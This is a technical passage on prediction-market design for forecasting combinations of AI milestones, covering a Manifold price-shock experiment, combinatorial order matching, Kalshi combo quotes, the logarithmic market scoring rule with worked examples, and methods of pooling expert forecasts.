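Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well traders correct a price that somebody has moved for no good reason. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, where people at the time traded with a currency they could convert only into donations to charity. Many of the questions were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed one bet in each of about two-thirds of the markets, chosen at random. Half of these bets raised the price by five percentage points and half lowered it by five. The remaining markets were the control group.

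The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the two groups, which traders with better information should have closed. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers included only markets that cost about $2 or less to move by five points, so these lasting errors were cheap to create.

In markets with at least the median number of traders, traders reversed 33% of the shock within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Even in the busiest quarter of markets, which averaged 56 traders, they reversed only 37%. Traders also reversed more of the shock when the question appeared on Metaculus as well (47% against 23%), perhaps because they had another estimate to compare with the price, though that difference is less certain statistically. Busier markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove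 that adding traders would speed up the correction.

A follow-up with a currency that people could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. However, the shocks were small enough that prices stayed believable, and traders might reverse larger shocks more fully.

Manifold's automated market maker let anyone who thought a price was wrong trade at once, so a lack of counterparties can't explain why these errors lasted. An automated market maker therefore doesn't guarantee that enough people will check and correct a price. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet. If the same 27 people had to watch all 256 states of eight milestones, there would be about one trader for every ten prices. The problem could be worse for long-dated AI questions. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would not resolve by the end of 2025 because such markets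 are less typical of other platforms, but they noted that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

### Collecting orders and matching related bets

A call market deals with the timing problem by collecting offers and clearing them together at fixed times, perhaps once a week. Traders don't have to leave offers exposed while they wait for a match, but they still have to choose the same contracts for a trade to happen.

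A combinatorial matching market relaxes that requirement by looking for sets of offers that can be filled together. Suppose one trader will sell "A and B" for $0.34, another will sell "A without B" for $0.14, and a third will pay $0.50 for a contract on A. No two of these offers match. But the first two contracts together pay $1 if A happens and nothing otherwise, so the organiser can buy both for $0.48, sell the third trader the contract on A for $0.50, and keep two cents without risk.

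Other matches are harder to spot. Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003), in *Betting Boolean-Style*, give an example with three offers:

- One trader will sell a contract on A for $0.50.
- Another will pay $0.50 for a bet that both events happen, which is cancelled if neither does.
- A third will pay $0.40 for a bet on A, which is cancelled if B happens.

The table shows what the organiser would gain or lose in each state, in dollars.

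| State | Sale of A | Bet on both | Bet on A without B | All three in full | 60% of the first two, all of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A happens, B does not | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| B happens, A does not | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither happens | −0.50 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

If the organiser fills all three offers completely, it loses 10 cents when neither event happens. If it fills 60% of the first two and all of the third, it can't lose money whatever happens. So the organiser can match these offers without risking a loss only if the traders will accept part of what they asked for.

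A computer can check every state when there are two events, but the search can become impractical when there are many. Fortnow and colleagues proved how hard it is in the worst case. Suppose a trader bids $0.50 for a contract on a long logical formula about the milestones. The organiser can accept that bid on its own without risk only if no state makes the formula true. Checking this is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

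The matching problem is co-NP-complete when the organiser can fill offers in part, which for practical purposes makes it as hard as satisfiability. If traders insist on all or nothing, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Even confirming that a proposed all-or-nothing match is safe can require an impractical search through the states. These are worst-case results, and many real sets of offers may be easy to match. Limiting the kinds of bet can also make matching easier. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) describes one easy case from the earlier work, in which traders may bet only that at least one of several events will happen, or that a single event will not.

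Matching works best when many bets depend on the same thing. Wang, Pennock and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market*, propose a way to match orders for options on one asset at different strike prices, which standard exchanges trade separately. Contracts on different scores in the Remote Labor Index have a similar structure, so matching could help there. For a mixed set of milestones, the lack of overlapping offers may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. Chen and colleagues note that a combinatorial matching market may fail to find any trades because traders divide their attention among so many outcomes. Matching also can't help a lone expert who has no counterparty.

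### Fewer contracts when events are independent

Another approach is to list fewer contracts and use independence to infer the remaining probabilities. If two milestones are independent, multiplying their prices gives the chance of both. David Pennock and Michael Wellman extended this idea to conditional independence, with markets structured like a Bayes net.

In the hidden-driver example, suppose 20 milestones all depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow, and are independent once the pace is known. One contract on the pace and two conditional contracts for each milestone, one for each pace, would give the whole joint distribution with 41 contracts instead of over a million.

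Using fewer securities works well only if traders agree about how the events depend on one another. According to Fortnow and colleagues, Pennock and Wellman showed that a smaller market can share out risk as well as a complete one if every trader's "risk-neutral" probabilities have the same independencies as the market. These probabilities combine what a trader believes with how much an extra dollar is worth to her in each state. The condition is easier to meet if each trader's appetite for a given bet doesn't depend on her wealth, because then traders' beliefs need only agree on which events are independent of each other once the neighbouring events in the graph are known.

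AI forecasters don't have that agreement, since they dispute even whether one underlying ability links the milestones. Someone who thinks B directly speeds up A couldn't bet on that link in the 41-contract market. The pace of progress would also need a definition that a judge could check, perhaps a threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Combinations priced on request

An exchange can also wait to price a combination until somebody asks for it. Kalshi does this on a large scale with "combos", which sports bettors call parlays. The user picks several outcomes, known as legs, and normally receives $1 per contract if every leg comes true and nothing otherwise.

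*Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that combos made up 61% of Kalshi's trading on the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, or $2.97 billion of $4.89 billion. Users traded 2,159,748 different combinations, with a median of about six legs. The dollar figures count each contract's maximum payout, even if the buyer paid less than a cent for it. The average payout volume per combination was about $1,375. Six independent legs at even odds would cost about 1.6 cents per dollar of payout, and at that price buyers would have paid only about $21 in total for the average combination.

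Kalshi obtains prices through a "request for quote". Kalshi's *Request for Quote (RFQ)* explains that the exchange sends the user's request to professional traders called market makers, who reply with quotes that the other makers can't see. If the user accepts the best quote, the maker who offered it has three seconds to confirm. Polymarket's *How Combos Work* describes a similar auction, and Gemini's *Combos Request-for-Quote (RFQ)* calls its version a "private, sealed-bid auction".

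This removes much of the coordination problem. Nobody has to leave offers open on millions of combinations, and the user doesn't need another bettor to think of the same one. But a maker can decline to quote. Kalshi's *Combos* warns that a request may go unfilled, and that makers are less likely to quote for long combinations, quiet markets and distant events. A combination of AI milestones with a deadline at the end of 2027 could fit all three descriptions. Makers also have reason to be cautious because of the no-trade argument, since a request on two AI milestones may well come from someone who knows more than they do, whereas a request on six football outcomes probably comes from a fan.

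AI questions qualify only if Kalshi chooses to admit them. In November 2025, Kalshi notified its US regulator that it planned to offer combinations of political and economic outcomes. *Kalshi Self-Certifies To Offer Politics, Economics Parlays* (O'Boyle, 2025) lists elections, central bank decisions and regulatory actions, but not AI milestones. Kalshi's contract terms, *POLITICALOUTCOMESINSET*, don't name AI either, though their examples are not exhaustive. The terms allow bets on how many outcomes in a set will happen, such as "at least three of these five", which would suit a planner worried about several milestones arriving together.

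Malpani's *Mapping Kalshi's RFQ Layer* reports on a test from May 2026 in which Oddpool, a company that tracks prediction markets, sent 270 requests for quotes. Thirteen automated makers answered the sports requests, but none answered any of the 96 requests on other subjects, which included interest rates, Bitcoin and a Tesla production target. The test covered only two evenings, and makers may have entered other subjects since.

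Even if makers did quote on AI milestones, their prices need not form one joint distribution. In Malpani's test, eight makers quoted only single contracts and the other five quoted only combinations. He thinks just one of those five accounted for correlations between the legs, but this is a guess based on its slowest quotes, which took between 1.4 and 4.4 seconds, much longer than any other maker's.

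Suppose A and B trade separately at $0.50 and $0.40. One maker assumes they are independent and quotes 0.5 × 0.4 = $0.20 for "A and B". Another knows they are correlated and quotes $0.15 for "A without B". Together, the two combinations pay exactly what a contract on A pays, but they cost $0.35 instead of $0.50. A trader who could buy both and sell A would make a certain profit of $0.15. Makers' margins and quotes that last only seconds might prevent her from doing so, but nothing in the auction forces the prices to agree. Buying "A and B" also doesn't change the listed price of either milestone unless the maker then trades those contracts.

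## The market maker that prices every combination

Hanson's automated market maker always quotes a price, and its prices are consistent with one another because they all come from one joint distribution. A sponsor, such as a ministry that wants the forecasts, covers the market maker's losses. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which is based on an older method of paying a single forecaster.

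### Paying one forecaster for an honest report

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she reported and the actual outcome. It is proper if reporting her true beliefs maximises her expected pay.

The most obvious rule isn't proper. Suppose a ministry pays the forecaster $100 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and she thinks milestone A has a 60% chance. An honest report earns her $60 if A happens and $40 if it doesn't, or $52 on average. If she reports 100% instead, she has a 60% chance of earning $100, or $60 on average, so she expects to earn more by exaggerating.

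The logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good introduced in 1952, pays

a + b ln(r)

where r is the probability she gave to the state that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, b sets the size of the stakes, and a is a constant. The table uses b = $100 and a = $69.31, so that a report of 50% pays nothing either way.

| Reported chance of A | Pay if A happens | Pay if A doesn't happen | Average pay if she believes 60% |
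|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $2.01 |
| 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 | −$0.24 |
| 90% | $58.78 | −$160.94 | −$29.11 |

Honesty is the best policy for any number of states. Suppose she believes the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, but reports r₁, r₂ and so on. Compared with an honest report, her expected pay changes by

b Σ pᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ)

The logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. The sum is therefore at most Σ pᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ rᵢ − Σ pᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Any report that differs from her beliefs lowers her expected pay.

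Other proper rules include the quadratic rule, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. With three or more states, the logarithmic rule is the only proper one under which her pay depends solely on the probability she gave to what happened.

A scoring rule works well with a lone expert, who would have nobody to bet with in an order book. With several experts, the ministry has to combine their reports. It could reasonably require that the combined forecast treat two events as independent if every expert does, and that the result be the same whether the experts take account of a piece of news before or after the ministry combines their forecasts. Hanson notes that the only method that meets both requirements is to copy one expert and ignore the rest.

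### Letting each forecaster replace the last

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoids the problem by having everyone work on one shared report. Anyone can replace the current report at any time. When the outcome is known, she receives the score of her own report and pays the score of the one she replaced. With the logarithmic rule, the constants cancel, and her profit in the state that occurs is

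b ln(new probability / old probability)

She gains if she raised the probability of that state and loses if she lowered it. She can't change the score of the old report, so she maximises her expected profit by maximising the expected score of the new one, which means reporting what she believes. This assumes that she is risk-neutral and considers only the current trade. A trader who expects to trade again might gain by hiding what she knows.

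Suppose the grader and the engineer use this system with b = 100. The grader first uses her evidence for A to change the opening table. The engineer then uses her separate evidence for B to change the grader's version.

| State | Opening | After grader | After engineer | Grader's profit | Engineer's profit | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.750 | $40.55 | $35.67 | $76.21 |
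| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.107 | $40.55 | −$74.19 | −$33.65 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.036 | −$69.31 | $35.67 | −$33.65 |
| Neither happens | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.107 | −$69.31 | −$74.19 | −$143.51 |

The last set of probabilities is the full-information posterior. Each forecaster pays off the previous one, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and final reports, however many people moved the probabilities in between. The sponsor makes money in three of the four states but loses money in the first, which is now by far the most likely. Under the final probabilities, the sponsor can expect to pay about $37.

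This expected loss also means that the no-trade theorem doesn't prevent trade here. The program will sell contracts on B to the engineer even though her wish to buy suggests that she has favourable evidence. If she raises the price of B from 0.40 to 0.67, she expects to make about $14. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) explains that a market maker that loses money on average gives traders as a group something to win, and that the loss is the price of the information.

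### From reports to prices

Most traders would rather buy and sell contracts than edit a table of probabilities. The two turn out to be equivalent. Let qᵢ be the number of $1 contracts on state i that the program has sold. It keeps track of the cost function

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

with one term for each state, and charges a trader the amount by which her purchase increases C. The price of a very small purchase of contracts on state i is

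pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

These prices are always between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they form a joint distribution. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives qᵢ − C = b ln(pᵢ). If state i occurs, a trader's profit is the number of contracts she bought on it minus what she paid, which is the change in qᵢ − C. By the equation above, this change is b ln(new price / old price), the same profit as before.

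*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) applies the same formulas to combinations. Buying ten contracts on A means buying ten on every state in which A happens. The price rises during the purchase, so a large order costs more per contract than a small one. With b = 100 and A at $0.50, ten contracts cost $5.12 and move the price to $0.525, while a hundred cost $62.01 and move it to $0.73.

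### A bet on B given A

Suppose a trader has no opinion about A but thinks B has an 80% chance if A happens. In a market with b = 100, she raises P(B | A) from its current 0.7 to 0.8.

| State | Before | After | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | 0.40 | 100 ln(0.40/0.35) = $13.35 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | 0.10 | 100 ln(0.10/0.15) = −$40.55 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0 |
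| Neither happens | 0.45 | 0.45 | $0 |

She buys 53.90 contracts on "A and B" and pays for them by selling 40.55 contracts on A. Her average price for B given A is therefore 40.55/53.90 = 0.752, which lies between the old conditional price of 0.70 and the new one of 0.80.

P(A) stays at 0.50, because the trade only shifts probability between the two states in which A happens. P(B) rises from 0.40 to 0.45, because the trade raises P(B | A) and the program leaves P(B | not A) at 0.1. If she thinks B is more closely tied to A but no more likely overall, she has to make a second trade that lowers P(B | not A).

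The same holds however many other milestones the market covers. Her profit is the same in every state where A and B both happen, so the program multiplies the probabilities of all those states by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. The trade therefore doesn't change P(C | A and B), P(C | A without B) or P(C | not A) for any third event C. It may change P(C) itself if C is more likely when B happens.

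Hanson proved that when there are at least three states, only the logarithmic rule guarantees that a bet on B given A leaves P(A) unchanged. The quadratic rule, for example, pays 2b times the probability of the state that occurred, minus b times the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, so every state's score depends on the whole report. Suppose a trader uses this rule to raise P(B | A) to 0.8, with no profit or loss if A doesn't happen. Changing only the probabilities of the two states where A happens would increase the sum of squares and cost her money if A fails. To break even in that case, she has to raise the probability of each state where A fails by about 0.011, which lowers P(A) from 0.50 to 0.478.

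She has then changed the forecast for A without knowing anything about it. Someone who does know about A could profit by changing it back, and the sponsor would be paying to correct an error its own rule caused. In a market where each specialist knows about a few milestones, this would keep happening.

### What the sponsor can lose

The sponsor loses most when the final report gives a probability of 1 to the state that occurs. If that state started with probability p, the loss is b ln(1/p). With n binary events and a uniform start, every state begins at 1/2^n, so the loss is at most

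b ln(2^n) = b n ln 2

For 20 milestones and b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $1,386. Twenty separate markets, each with its own LMSR and the same b, could lose up to $69.31 each, for the same total. So the sponsor gets prices for all 1,048,576 states and every combination of them without risking more money.

A uniform start wastes money, however, because the sponsor pays traders to enter information that everyone already has. If the sponsor starts from its own best estimate instead, its expected loss when traders become certain of the outcome is b times the entropy of that estimate. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and it equals the average of ln(1/p) over the states, with each state weighted by its probability p. In the invented table, the joint entropy is 1.161, while the separate entropies of A and B are 0.693 and 0.673, which sum to 1.366. The joint entropy is never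 more than the sum of the separate ones, and it is lower whenever the events are correlated, because learning about one event removes some of the uncertainty about the other.

| With b = 100 | One joint market | Two separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss from a uniform start | $138.63 | $138.63 |
| Expected loss from the invented table, if traders become certain | $116.11 | $136.62 |
| Maximum loss from the invented table | $299.57 | $160.94 |

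Starting from a confident correlated estimate lowers the sponsor's average loss but raises the largest possible one, as the last row shows. The table gives only a 5% chance that B happens without A. If it does, and traders predict it, the sponsor loses 100 ln(1/0.05) = $299.57. A sponsor with a strict budget could open with less extreme probabilities or use a lower b.

The sponsor can also add milestones later. Brown and McCormick show that a new event can enter at a price of 0.5, independent of all the others, without changing any existing price. The number of states doubles, and the maximum loss rises by b ln 2, or $69.31 here. Traders then have to add any correlations between the new milestone and the others through their trades.

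### Weak incentives on unlikely conditions

The program will quote a price for any combination, but someone still has to find it worth correcting. If the trader in the example is right that P(B | A) is 0.8, her expected profit is

0.5 × (0.8 × $13.35 − 0.2 × $40.55) = $1.29

The factor of 0.5 is the probability of A. If A had a probability of only 0.01, the same correction would be worth 2.6 cents. (In general, the expected profit from a correction is b times the KL divergence between the trader's distribution and the market's.)

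This brings back the problem of thin trading in a different form. A trader who knows something about an obscure combination can always bet on it, but may have little reason to. Unlikely conditions are also common in a large market. For example, a condition that requires seven independent events, each at even odds, has a probability below 0.01.

The sponsor could raise b, but it would have to go from 100 to 5,000 to make the correction worth $1.29 again when A has a probability of 0.01. The maximum loss from a uniform start would then be $6,931 with two milestones and $69,315 with 20. Every other bet in the market would also become 50 times as rewarding, including bets on famous milestones, where traders need no extra incentive.

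Traders have more incentive to correct the price if the condition becomes more likely, so they may do so eventually. That could be too late for a planner preparing for an unlikely but serious combination. AI forecasters might help, since a program that can produce a good conditional forecast for less than two cents could profit from corrections that aren't worth a person's time.

### Choosing b

The parameter b controls both how far a given amount of money moves a price and how much the sponsor can lose. This table assumes that a trader raises the price of A from 0.5 to 0.6 and that 0.6 is the right probability.

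| b | Amount she risks | Her expected profit | Sponsor's maximum loss, 2 events | Sponsor's maximum loss, 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.23 | $0.20 | $13.86 | $139 |
| 100 | $22.31 | $2.01 | $138.63 | $1,386 |
| 1,000 | $223.14 | $20.14 | $1,386.29 | $13,863 |

A few dollars can move the price a long way when b is too low, but traders may not have enough money to bring the price to the right level when b is too high. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) separates these effects. In its model, traders dislike risk, each has a noisy estimate of the truth, and they trade one at a time in random order.

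The error in the market's price has three parts. Sampling error arises because the number of traders is limited, and it doesn't depend on b. Market-maker bias is the gap between the price traders would reach by trading among themselves and the price at which they stop trading with the market maker. It is roughly proportional to b when b is small. Convergence error arises because prices may not have settled yet, and it shrinks faster with each trade when b is larger.

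The bias arises because, in this model, the LMSR has the same effect on the price as an extra trader who believes the opening probabilities and has an appetite for risk of b. Suppose A opens at 0.5, every trader thinks its probability is 0.8, and their combined appetite for risk also equals b. The price then settles at 0.67. If b is a tenth of their combined appetite, the price reaches 0.78.

Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders in a market with five possible outcomes. Prices were more accurate with a larger b when there were few trades and with a smaller b when there were many. They conclude that b should rise in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend. This is hard to follow in a new market on AI milestones because the sponsor has to set b before knowing who will trade.

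They compared one LMSR over a set of mutually exclusive outcomes with a separate yes-or-no market maker for each outcome, whose prices need not add up to 1. When b was set to give both designs the same bias, neither needed more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach a given accuracy, so keeping the prices consistent didn't make the market reach accurate prices much faster. However, the model assumes that each trader has a consistent opinion about every outcome, while someone who follows AI milestones may know about only two or three.

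With 20 milestones and b = 100, separate market makers for all 1,048,576 states could lose at least $36 million in total, compared with $1,386 for the LMSR.

Whether the subsidy is worth paying depends on how many people would trade without it. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies such as Inkling and Augur adopted market scoring rules, as did the research projects SciCast and Good Judgment. But the busiest markets now use order books, and Polymarket switched to one after starting with an automated market maker. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that an automated market maker is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce, but that traders can set prices themselves once there are enough of them. Counterparties would probably stay scarce in markets on combinations of AI milestones.

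### Collateral

A trader who can't pay her losses is in effect betting with the sponsor's money, so the program has to check that she can cover the worst outcome. For the bet on B given A, she has to set aside $40.55. Her expected profit of $1.29 is a return of about 3% on that sum, and she may have to wait until the end of 2027 to collect it. If A has a probability of 0.01, she still has to set aside the same amount, but the expected return falls to 0.06%. Hanson warns that demanding cash for every bet would greatly discourage corrections that affect only a small part of the distribution.

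One remedy is to let traders use earlier bets as collateral. Suppose she already owns 41 contracts on A. They pay $41 if A happens without B, which covers her possible loss of $40.55, so she needs no new cash. In general, the program can accept a trade if her balance stays above zero in every possible state. This is easy to check for a dozen or so events but can be very hard for many more. Hanson suggests that in hard cases the trader could supply a proof that her existing bets cover the new one, since checking a proof is often easier than finding it.

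Traders also forgo the return they could have earned elsewhere on their collateral while they wait for the outcome. Hanson points out that contracts could pay in shares of a stock index fund instead of dollars. Traders would then deposit shares as collateral, and these would keep earning a return during the wait.

### Market makers that adjust their own liquidity

In the LMSR, b stays the same however much people trade. Li and Vaughan illustrate this in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* with an election between two parties. The program's prices are the same whether it has sold 100 contracts on the Democrats and none on the Republicans, or 10,100 on the Democrats and 10,000 on the Republicans. A purchase of the same size also moves prices by the same amount in both cases, although the second market has had far more trading.

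Abraham Othman and colleagues proposed a version in which b grows with the number of contracts sold, so that prices become steadier as trading increases. The prices then add up to more than 1, and the excess can give the market maker a profit. Traders can only buy contracts, because anyone who could sell a contract on every outcome at those prices would make a guaranteed profit. To bet against an outcome, they buy contracts on all the others.

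This steadiness makes prices less informative. If a contract on A and a contract against A each cost $0.52, nobody who thinks the probability of A is between 48% and 52% has a reason to trade. Li and Vaughan show that every market maker in the class they study, where liquidity grows with trading, has such a range. The designer can narrow it, but this reduces potential profit.

*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) combines several market makers with different values of b and adjusts their weights after every trade. In its simulations, liquidity rose during sustained trading and fell as the sponsor's possible losses built up. Prices can still reach any set of probabilities, and the sponsor's loss is still limited to an amount close to the largest limit among the combined market makers.

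The design needs a fee because traders could otherwise make riskless profits when the weights change. Nueve and colleagues note that the fee may make very small trades unprofitable. A three-cent fee would exceed the 2.6-cent expected profit from correcting P(B | A) when A has a 1% chance.

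## How trading pools what different experts know

The LMSR pays people to correct prices one after another. Instead of running a market, a sponsor could ask each expert for a joint distribution and combine the answers with a formula, which statisticians call opinion pooling. But the right formula depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and the sponsor can't tell that from their probabilities.

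### Three ways to combine forecasts

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of those probabilities. With two equally weighted experts, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without averaging them. If the experts started from a shared distribution, the formula also has to divide by that distribution once for every expert after the first, so that it is counted only once.

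The table applies all three to the grader, who had evidence about milestone A, and the engineer, who had separate evidence about B.

| Method | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Multiplicative pooling, divided by the shared starting table | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Only multiplicative pooling reaches the full-information posterior, which is the probability given all the experts' evidence combined. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that logarithmic pooling suits experts who interpret the same information differently, while multiplicative pooling suits experts with separate private information. If several climate experts each have private evidence that raises their probability for an event to 0.9, the group's probability should be higher than 0.9, but any average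 would leave it at 0.9.

Linear pooling also can't give each expert more weight on her own subject. Suppose the sponsor takes P(A) from the grader and P(B) from the engineer, but averages their figures for "A and B" and for "neither". The chance that at least one milestone happens is 0.750 + 0.667 − 0.554 = 0.863, and the chance that neither happens is 0.238. These should add up to 1, but their sum is about 1.10.

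### Why no formula meets every reasonable condition

If a pooling formula treats two events as independent whenever every expert does, and gives the same result whether shared news arrives before or after pooling, it must copy one expert, called a "dictator". A sponsor might also want to be able to drop an event from the list without changing the other events' pooled probabilities, but combining that condition with either of the others also produces a dictator. Hanson takes this result from a survey of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986).

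Linear pooling meets the condition about dropped events but neither of the others. Suppose one expert gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and then public news arrives that is three times as likely if A will happen as if it won't. Averaging the forecasts first gives 0.70, and updating on the news raises that to 0.875. If the experts update first, their forecasts become 0.964 and 0.75, which average 0.857. Someone who controlled the news could therefore change the pooled forecast by choosing whether to release it before or after pooling.

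Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence correctly, but its forecast for one event can change depending on which other events are included. Suppose two experts both give A a probability of 0.5. If A happens, one gives B a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If A fails, both give B 0.5. Pooling only their forecasts for A gives A a probability of 0.5, but pooling their forecasts for all four combinations of A and B gives it 0.375. The formula lowers the probability of the combinations in which A happens because the experts disagree about them, even though they agree on the probability of A itself.

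It is less clear that a formula should preserve independence. Suppose an optimist gives milestones A and B a 90% chance each, a pessimist gives them 10% each, and both consider the milestones independent. The linear pool gives each milestone a 50% chance but gives both together 41%, when independence would imply 25%. That is reasonable if the sponsor doesn't know which expert to believe, because A happening would be evidence that the optimist is right, and so that B will happen too. Dietrich and List argue that a formula should preserve independence only where it reflects how events cause one another. Logarithmic pooling preserves independence when A and B are the only events on the list, but adding a third event can break it.

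### Identical forecasts from different evidence

An example using the hidden driver shows what all these formulas lack. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Two experts each see a signal that is right 70% of the time. Both signals indicate fast progress, so each expert reports a 0.70 probability that progress is fast.

If the signals are independent given the pace, the pooled probability should be

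(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.845

If both experts read the same report, there is only one signal, so the probability should stay at 0.70. The difference also applies to the milestones.

| | P(fast) | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 0.845 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Same report | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

As with the two graders who each reported 0.75, identical forecasts leave a formula no way to tell the cases apart. Linear and logarithmic pooling always give 0.70, and multiplicative pooling always gives 0.845. If the sponsor knew that half of such pairs of experts shared a source, the best single answer would be 0.75, which is right on average but wrong in each case. (It is nearer to 0.70 because agreement is itself evidence of a shared source.)

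Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, propose combining forecasters' evidence instead of their probabilities. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both estimate a 30% chance of heads. If the next ten tosses all came up heads, someone relying on Ahmed's tosses would raise the estimate to 40/110, or 36%, while someone relying on Beatrice's would raise it to 13/20, or 65%. A group that pools the tosses, without double-counting any that both people saw, knows how far to move its estimate. But its members have to share their evidence and identify the overlap. A sponsor who has only two analysts' probabilities can use the method to help judge whether a combined forecast is reasonable, but not to calculate one.

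### What a second trader can learn from the price

Suppose the first expert trades in an LMSR with b = $100 and moves the price of "fast" from $0.50 to $0.70. The second expert's own information also implies a 70% chance, and she would give that answer in a survey wherever the information came from. In the market, she sees the new price and can take the source of her information into account. If it came from a report that everyone has read, she can assume that the price already includes it and leave the price alone, but if it came from her own unpublished trials, she can raise the price to $0.845.

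She has a financial reason to make this distinction. If she counts the shared report twice and raises the price to $0.845, she loses $6.61 on average. If her evidence is independent and she doesn't trade, she gives up an expected profit of $5.66. If she thinks there is an even chance that the first trader used the same source, she should move the price to about $0.75.

The sponsor also doesn't have to decide who is an expert on what. Hanson points out that traders choose the topics they think they know best, and those who overrate themselves lose money. In a combinatorial market, the grader can change P(A) and leave P(B | A) to the engineer, which avoids the inconsistent totals that topic-by-topic weights produced.

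This works only if the second trader understands why the price moved. She might mistake a careless bet for evidence and base her own trades on it. The risk is real, since Rasooly and Rozzi's arbitrary bets on Manifold still affected prices 60 days later.

### Why repeated exposure leads to agreement

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates.

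For example, suppose the best score on the Remote Labor Index at the end of 2027 is equally likely to fall in any of nine bands, and a contract pays $1 if it falls in band 3 or 4. The grader knows whether the score is in bands 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The engineer knows whether it is in bands 1–4, bands 5–8 or band 9. Each knows which groups of bands the other can tell apart. The true band is 1, and they take turns moving the price to their honest estimate.

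| Trader | Price | What the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 1/3 | The band isn't 7, 8 or 9, or she would have chosen 0 |
| Engineer | 1/2 | The band is in 1–4, or she would have chosen 0 |
| Grader | 1/3 | The band isn't 4, or she would have chosen 1 |
| Engineer | 1/3 | They now agree |

The grader never changes her mind, but the engineer learns from her return to 1/3 that band 4 is ruled out. That leaves both of them with bands 1–3, which is exactly what their combined information implies.

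Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page extended this reasoning in 1986 to people who see only a public summary of what everyone has done, as traders do when they watch a price. However, these results all assume that people start with the same probabilities, and people who forecast AI milestones often don't. Two forecasters could draw different conclusions from the same trade, and the theorems don't guarantee that they would end up agreeing.

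### Prices that everyone accepts but that reveal nothing

People can agree without having pooled their information. Suppose milestones A and B are independent and each has an even chance of happening. The grader knows whether A will happen, and the engineer knows whether B will. The only contract pays $1 if exactly one of the milestones happens.

If the grader knows that A will happen, she values the contract at $0.50, because it pays only if B fails. If she knows that A will fail, she also values it at $0.50, because it pays only if B happens. The engineer is in the same position. Neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays at $0.50 and neither learns anything, although together they know exactly what the contract is worth.

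Adding a contract on each milestone fixes this. The grader's trades move the price of A's contract close to 0 or 1. The engineer can then work out whether exactly one milestone will happen and move the price of the original contract accordingly.

Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give an example about a US presidential election. An Iowa voter knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and a Washington analyst knows whether the candidate needs to win or lose it to become president. If the only contract is on the presidency, its price can stay at $0.50. Adding a contract on the caucus lets the two traders combine what they know.

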